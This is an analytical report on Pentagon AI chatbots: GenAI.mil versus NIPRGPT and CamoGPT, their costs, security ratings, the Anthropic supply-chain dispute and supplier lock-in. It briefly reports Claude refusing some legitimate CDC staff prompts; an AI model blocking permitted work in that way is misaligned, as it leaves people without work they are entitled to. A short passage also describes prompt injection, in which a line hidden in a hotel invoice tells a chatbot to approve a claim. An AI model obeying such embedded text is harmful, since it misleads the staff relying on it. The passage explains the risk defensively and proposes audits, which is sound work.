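Early users disagreed about GenAI.mil. In DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*, published about a week after the launch, a senior Army official called Gemini "one of the better, if not the best" of the models the military had given him. An infantry corporal had used it to write standard operating procedures for his company, and its output included points he had not considered. A reservist found its 60-day training plans acceptable, but they lacked doctrinal terms and contained some "AI slop". A senior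 enlisted leader in the Air Force refused to use it until someone told him which tasks it was for.

An anonymous defence official told DefenseScoop that people were "furious" because GenAI.mil could do less than NIPRGPT. The same official objected that Gemini drew on stored web pages unless the user turned that setting off. Earlier military chatbots answered from collections of documents that a person or unit had chosen, so someone asking about travel claims could limit the tool to the current regulation. With Gemini's default setting, the answer might include an out-of-date summary from the web. The Pentagon had advertised access to Google Search as a way to reduce invented facts. Web access could reduce errors on some questions and introduce them on others, but neither the official nor the Pentagon offered measurements.

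The official's complaint was about the first week and may be out of date, since GenAI.mil has since added tools for building agents and models from two more companies. Training has been slower to expand. DefenseScoop reported that by June, 50,000 people had signed up for it and there was still a waiting list.

Claims about saved time are no better supported. Michael gave the example of an annual report to Congress that would take staff 200 hours and that GenAI.mil could help finish in five. He did not name the report or say whether the five hours included checking the draft for mistakes, which could take most of the time for a report to Congress. The Department of War has also said the site cut many tasks "from months to days".

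No public study appears to have compared users of a government-built tool with users of GenAI.mil on the same work. Such a study would not be difficult to run. Two groups could be timed as they answered the same questions about a travel regulation and checked their answers, which an expert would then mark. It is too late to test NIPRGPT this way, but the Army still has CamoGPT, its Workspace and GenAI.mil.

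### What the Pentagon paid

NIPRGPT was free to its users, but the Air Force paid the salaries of Collen Roller's team, supplied the computers and by 2025 had at least one contractor working on the tool. The Air Force does not seem to have published the total cost. The Army pays for the soldiers and contracted developers who work on CamoGPT, for its hosting, and for a subscription to the Workspace.

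The best-known figures for commercial AI are the 2025 contracts with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, worth up to $200 million each and up to $800 million in total. That total is not a fair comparison with the cost of three people at a laboratory in Rome, New York, for two reasons.

"Up to" means the most that the government may spend under the contract. It can order a small part of that and stop. The contracts also cover far more than an office chatbot, including language models, systems of agents and cloud infrastructure, according to DefenseScoop. Anthropic won one, but its model never reached GenAI.mil because the company fell out with the Pentagon over terms of use. OpenAI won its contract about 14 months before staff could use ChatGPT on the site. Some of the money may have gone into adapting ChatGPT, but the contract's full value can't be treated as the price of the chatbot.

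Dividing Google's $200 million ceiling by GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users gives about $118 per user. The actual cost could be a small fraction of that if the Pentagon ordered little, or higher if it also paid Google under other agreements.

The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell's $100 million budget is no better as a substitute for GenAI.mil's cost. CDAO announced it a year before GenAI.mil opened, and only about a third was for pilots of frontier models.

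xAI offered Grok to federal agencies for $0.42, as Executive Gov reported, and OpenAI and Anthropic offered their products for $1 a year. All three offers came through the General Services Administration's OneGov programme, which negotiates discounts for the whole government. These promotional prices are for standard federal products, whereas GenAI.mil uses versions that the companies have adapted for the military and run in a separate environment. The Pentagon's announcements of Grok and ChatGPT do not mention a price.

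A low entry price may matter less as people use the tools more. Suppliers often charge for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mohammed Husain, who leads cyber work at OpenAI, said in June that the most valuable tasks consume the most tokens, and that he expected customers to pay more attention to the cost of each completed task, according to Defense One. Asking a chatbot to summarise one regulation costs little. An agent that reads a thousand travel claims, checks each against the regulation and drafts replies could use thousands of times as many tokens, and the Pentagon would pay for all of them under a contract that charges by the token. With a government-built tool, heavier use would mean paying for more computers and electricity.

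A fair comparison would add up each tool's costs for models, computing, staff, security approval, training and support over the same year, then divide the total by the number of people who used the tool that year, counted in the same way. How users are counted can change the result a good deal. GenAI.mil's cost per person would be four times as high for half a million power users as for 2 million weekly users. An analyst would also have to decide how to treat shared costs. Roller's three-person team was cheap partly because it built on software that AFRL already had, and GenAI.mil runs on data centres that Google built for all its customers.

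The Pentagon has asked for nearly $30 billion for fiscal 2027 to buy AI supercomputers and modernise the military's computing infrastructure. Much of that capacity would serve purposes other than office chatbots, so its cost should not be attributed to GenAI.mil. But the request makes it harder to argue that buying commercial models will save the Pentagon from paying for its own computers.

Buying commercial tools has not ended duplicate spending either. When GenAI.mil arrived, officials told DefenseScoop that it might duplicate what the services had already spent on NIPRGPT, CamoGPT and Ask Sage. Of those three tools, only NIPRGPT closed.

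### Three weeks to move out

The Air Force had planned to retire NIPRGPT during 2026. After GenAI.mil opened on 9 December, the Air Force told staff that NIPRGPT would close on 31 December, 22 days after GenAI.mil opened.

DefenseScoop reported that NIPRGPT users lost their chat histories and workspaces, and that their uploaded files did not move to GenAI.mil automatically. The Air Force told them to export or recreate anything important themselves, but gave them no export tool. This was a minor nuisance for people who had only asked for summaries, since finished memos and slides should already have been in official records. It was worse for the acquisition staff who had built a shared workflow on NIPRGPT, because they had to copy out their instructions and retest them on a different model.

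The Air Force has not put a figure on the time users spent rescuing or rebuilding work during the move, and such time does not appear in any contract. For illustration, if one in ten of the 700,000 users spent an hour on this, the total would be 70,000 hours, or about 34 years of full-time work for one person.

The decision to buy was only partly to blame for the disruption. AFRL had always expected its users to move to commercial products, and the move would have been much easier if they had had a few more months with a working export button. The same problem could return on a larger scale. By June, staff had created more than 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil, and they would have to rebuild many of them if the Pentagon changed supplier and the agents could not be transferred.

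## Security and dependence on suppliers: what the record shows

### The Army's block

The Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks eight months before the Air Force closed the tool. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, told Breaking Defense that its "security posture wasn't where we felt comfortable". He was most concerned about personal information and, in a couple of instances, sensitive contract data. The Army also blocked other government tools, which he did not name.

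Garciga also had to consider records, because the public can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act, and an AI prompt can be one. His memo, the U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025), requires whoever owns an AI system to capture prompts and answers, work out which count as official records, and be able to find them when a request arrives. If an officer asks a chatbot whether the travel regulation covers a general's hotel bill, the Army might have to release both the question and the answer. The memo appeared in August 2025, four months after the block, so NIPRGPT cannot have violated it, but the laws behind it are much older.

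Gabriel Chiulli, chief technology officer of the Army's Enterprise Cloud Management Agency, described the block as part of a move from experiments to everyday use. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Army wanted "a governance framework for AI used in a production state". Garciga was also planning for everyday use and expected to deploy more commercial platforms like the Army's Workspace, according to DefenseScoop.

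The Army blocked NIPRGPT before the Workspace launched, probably by a few weeks, though accounts differ. Breaking Defense puts the block after the Workspace went online in May 2025, but in the same article Garciga dates the decision to April, as does Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Army announced the launch on 15 May. ExecutiveBiz reported that the Army had announced the Workspace in April, so Army leaders already knew what they would offer instead, and soldiers had CamoGPT in the meantime.

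### The Air Force's answer

Waterman (2025) reported the block on 25 June in *Army Blocks Air Force’s AI Program Over Data Security Concerns*. Thirteen days later, the Air Force cleared its NIPRGPT security FAQ for publication. The Department of the Air Force did not mention the Army in it but answered most of the complaints about cybersecurity. NIPRGPT had an authority to operate and an IL5 rating, and independent assessors had checked it against federal and military security rules. A Pentagon red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, had tested the infrastructure and the models. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the military's network, was watching for threats.

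The Air Force published no results from these tests and treated design details as controlled information, so outsiders could not check its account. It also left out records retention and freedom-of-information requests, which were half of Garciga's case.

Both services could still have been right, because an authority to operate granted by one official need not satisfy another. Army officials answer for the Army's data and may accept less risk. They had reserved similar decisions for themselves before. In the U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), they told commands to get approval from the Army's chief information officer before using government data to create or retrain AI tools on commercial networks.

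The Army also wanted to do things that NIPRGPT's rules excluded. The Air Force barred personal information from the tool. Garciga may have meant that the Army needed a chatbot that could handle such information, which would make NIPRGPT the wrong product, or that soldiers were entering it anyway and a ban in the terms of use was too weak. The Air Force's list of forbidden material does not include sensitive contract data, so the two services may have disagreed about the risk of entering it.

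The Air Force has not said when NIPRGPT moved up to IL5, so the tool may also have been less secure in April than in July.

The block is weak evidence against government-built tools in general, because the Army kept running its own, CamoGPT. The Army objected to depending on another service's judgement of risk, and it could have objected equally to a commercial product that the Air Force had approved.

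### What an IL5 rating covers

GenAI.mil has the same security rating as NIPRGPT, and this rating is the only public measure of security that applies to both. *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the military versions of ChatGPT and Grok received it, as Gemini had before them.

The IL5 rating concerns how a cloud service protects the data it holds, including who can access the data and how the provider separates it from other customers' data. If a clerk uploads a batch of sensitive travel claims to an IL5 service, outsiders should not be able to read them. The rating does not assure the clerk that the chatbot will apply the travel regulation correctly. An IL5 service may also restrict the data users can enter. NIPRGPT, for example, held the rating but barred personal information.

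The rating also gives little protection against manipulated inputs. In a trick known as prompt injection, someone could hide a line in a hotel invoice telling the chatbot to approve the claim. If the chatbot follows the instruction, the clerk gets bad advice even though no data has leaked. The risk grows when staff give the chatbot tools that let it approve the claim itself.

The Air Force warned NIPRGPT's users that answers could be false and that checking them was the user's job. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, raised a similar concern about GenAI.mil, telling Air & Space Forces Magazine that people might place too much confidence in systems that are sometimes "quite unreliable". The Air Force also warned about data aggregation, as the Space Force had in 2023.

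The Pentagon tests how some models behave, separately from the cloud rating. According to evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), cloud providers and the Pentagon tested each new version of Anthropic's Claude before it went into use. They gave it prompts that imitated real work, then compared its behaviour with a baseline and with human responses. Officials may do the same for the models on GenAI.mil, but they do not seem to have published any scores.

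No independent comparison of the two kinds of tool seems to exist, and neither the Pentagon's Inspector General nor the Government Accountability Office appears to have published one. Claims that either kind is safer rely on ratings and on assurances from the officials who run the tools. A useful audit would put the same documents, including some with hidden instructions, through CamoGPT and GenAI.mil and count the errors and leaks.

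### The dispute over Claude

Claude also had IL5 clearance, which the General Services Administration and the Pentagon granted in June 2025, so its security rating does not explain why it was kept off GenAI.mil.

The Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing GenAI.mil in autumn 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

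Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. Anthropic forbade both uses, but it and the Pentagon disagreed about who would decide whether a particular use was forbidden. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

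The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander in the middle of an operation might not have time to call a vendor for an exception. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed one. Thayer (2026) argues more generally, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, that a vendor creates uncertainty for the people who depend on its product when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration.

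Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept, or he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created mainly with hostile foreign suppliers in mind. Hegseth also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

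Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the results conflict.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She permanently blocked the designation under one of the laws, MeriTalk reported, but left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor. By then the government had backed away from its main technical claim, that Anthropic could use a back door to access Claude after the Pentagon installed it. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

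On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a national-security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing in May, he and Judge Neomi Rao had suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability applies equally to Gemini, ChatGPT and the open models in CamoGPT, so the government's distrust set Anthropic apart.

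On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. For now, the September ruling allows the Pentagon to exclude Claude.

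### How much power a supplier has

The dispute seems to support Toh and Mullins's warning that renting AI limits the military's control. Anthropic refused terms that the Pentagon wanted, and the Pentagon went without Claude on GenAI.mil.

But Anthropic had less power over the Claude models already in military use than the argument suggests. Its limits existed only in the contract. The company could not see what the Pentagon typed, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon or a contractor had installed it. It could refuse to supply the next version, which matters because models age quickly. However, it was Trump and Hegseth who ended the supply. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch vendors if it wanted to. Michael still seemed to want a deal the day after the designation, when he emailed Amodei a draft with the words "I think we are very close here."

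This evidence may not apply to GenAI.mil. Anthropic gave its models to others to run, whereas Google makes Gemini and runs the computers behind it. Google therefore has more practical ways to change or interrupt the service, although its contract and the Pentagon's security rules may forbid it from using them.

Neither of Anthropic's limits would affect routine office work, such as looking up a travel regulation. A smaller incident in 2025 is more relevant to that kind of work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its staff's prompts, presumably because of safeguards designed for the general public. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, and Judge Lin saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. Still, a supplier's safety settings had interfered with legitimate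 government work, and staff had to wait for the supplier to help.

### Several suppliers on one site

Michael thinks the Pentagon should have more suppliers. He told reporters in September that its mistake was being "solely reliant on one model", whoever made it. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), about 90% of the classified work that had used Claude had moved elsewhere by then, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. He said users of the Maven targeting platform preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster, though he was defending his own decision.

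The move shows that the Pentagon can replace a supplier even in classified systems, but it took at least six months. That was slightly longer than the 180 days first allowed, although the court cases may have changed the timetable. Having alternatives also strengthened the Pentagon's bargaining position. In February Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from".

For almost nine months GenAI.mil offered the office workforce only Gemini, while Michael was criticising reliance on a single model elsewhere. If Google had left during that time, replacing Gemini might have taken about as long as the 203-day wait for ChatGPT. Since 31 August staff have had two alternatives to Gemini.

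That protects access to a chatbot better than it protects the work people have done with one. If Google withdrew tomorrow, the clerk could put the travel regulation into ChatGPT the same morning. But an agent that the clerk had spent weeks building in Gemini might not transfer, and NIPRGPT's users have already had to change platforms without an export tool. To avoid lock-in, the Pentagon would need to keep instructions, documents and test questions in a form that it controls and other models can use, and to test a switch before it had to make one.

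Having a choice of suppliers also depends on companies being willing to sell. Anthropic told the appeals court that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. Suppliers have not left in large numbers since. OpenAI and xAI joined GenAI.mil six months after the designation, but both had agreed to join before it, so their joining is weak evidence of whether new companies will hesitate.

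Some officials have kept using Claude privately. One told DefenseScoop that they paid for it at home and did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official mostly blamed GenAI.mil's lack of connections to email and other software, and did not describe putting government data into the private account. But if staff start doing so because a private chatbot works better, the Pentagon will again have the problem that NIPRGPT was supposed to solve.

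### What owning the platform changes

A government-built platform that uses commercial models is exposed to the same disputes. NIPRGPT reportedly offered Claude. If it had still been open in March 2026, AFRL would have had to remove Claude, because the removal order covered all Pentagon systems. USAi, a platform that the General Services Administration runs for federal agencies, did lose its Anthropic models. The agency announced on 27 February that it was suspending all of them immediately.

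Owning the platform makes such a loss easier to handle. Developers can connect another model while people keep the same login, files and saved instructions, though they would need to check that the instructions still worked. A commercial platform with models from several companies, such as the Army's Workspace, can offer the same advantage, but the Army then depends on Ask Sage for the platform instead of on any one model company.

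CamoGPT is better protected against losing a supplier because the Army runs copies of open models on its own computers. Meta cannot switch off a copy of Llama that the Army has already downloaded. But the CamoGPT team still relies on companies to publish new models. If those companies stopped, soldiers would still have a working chatbot, but it would fall further behind commercial ones over time.
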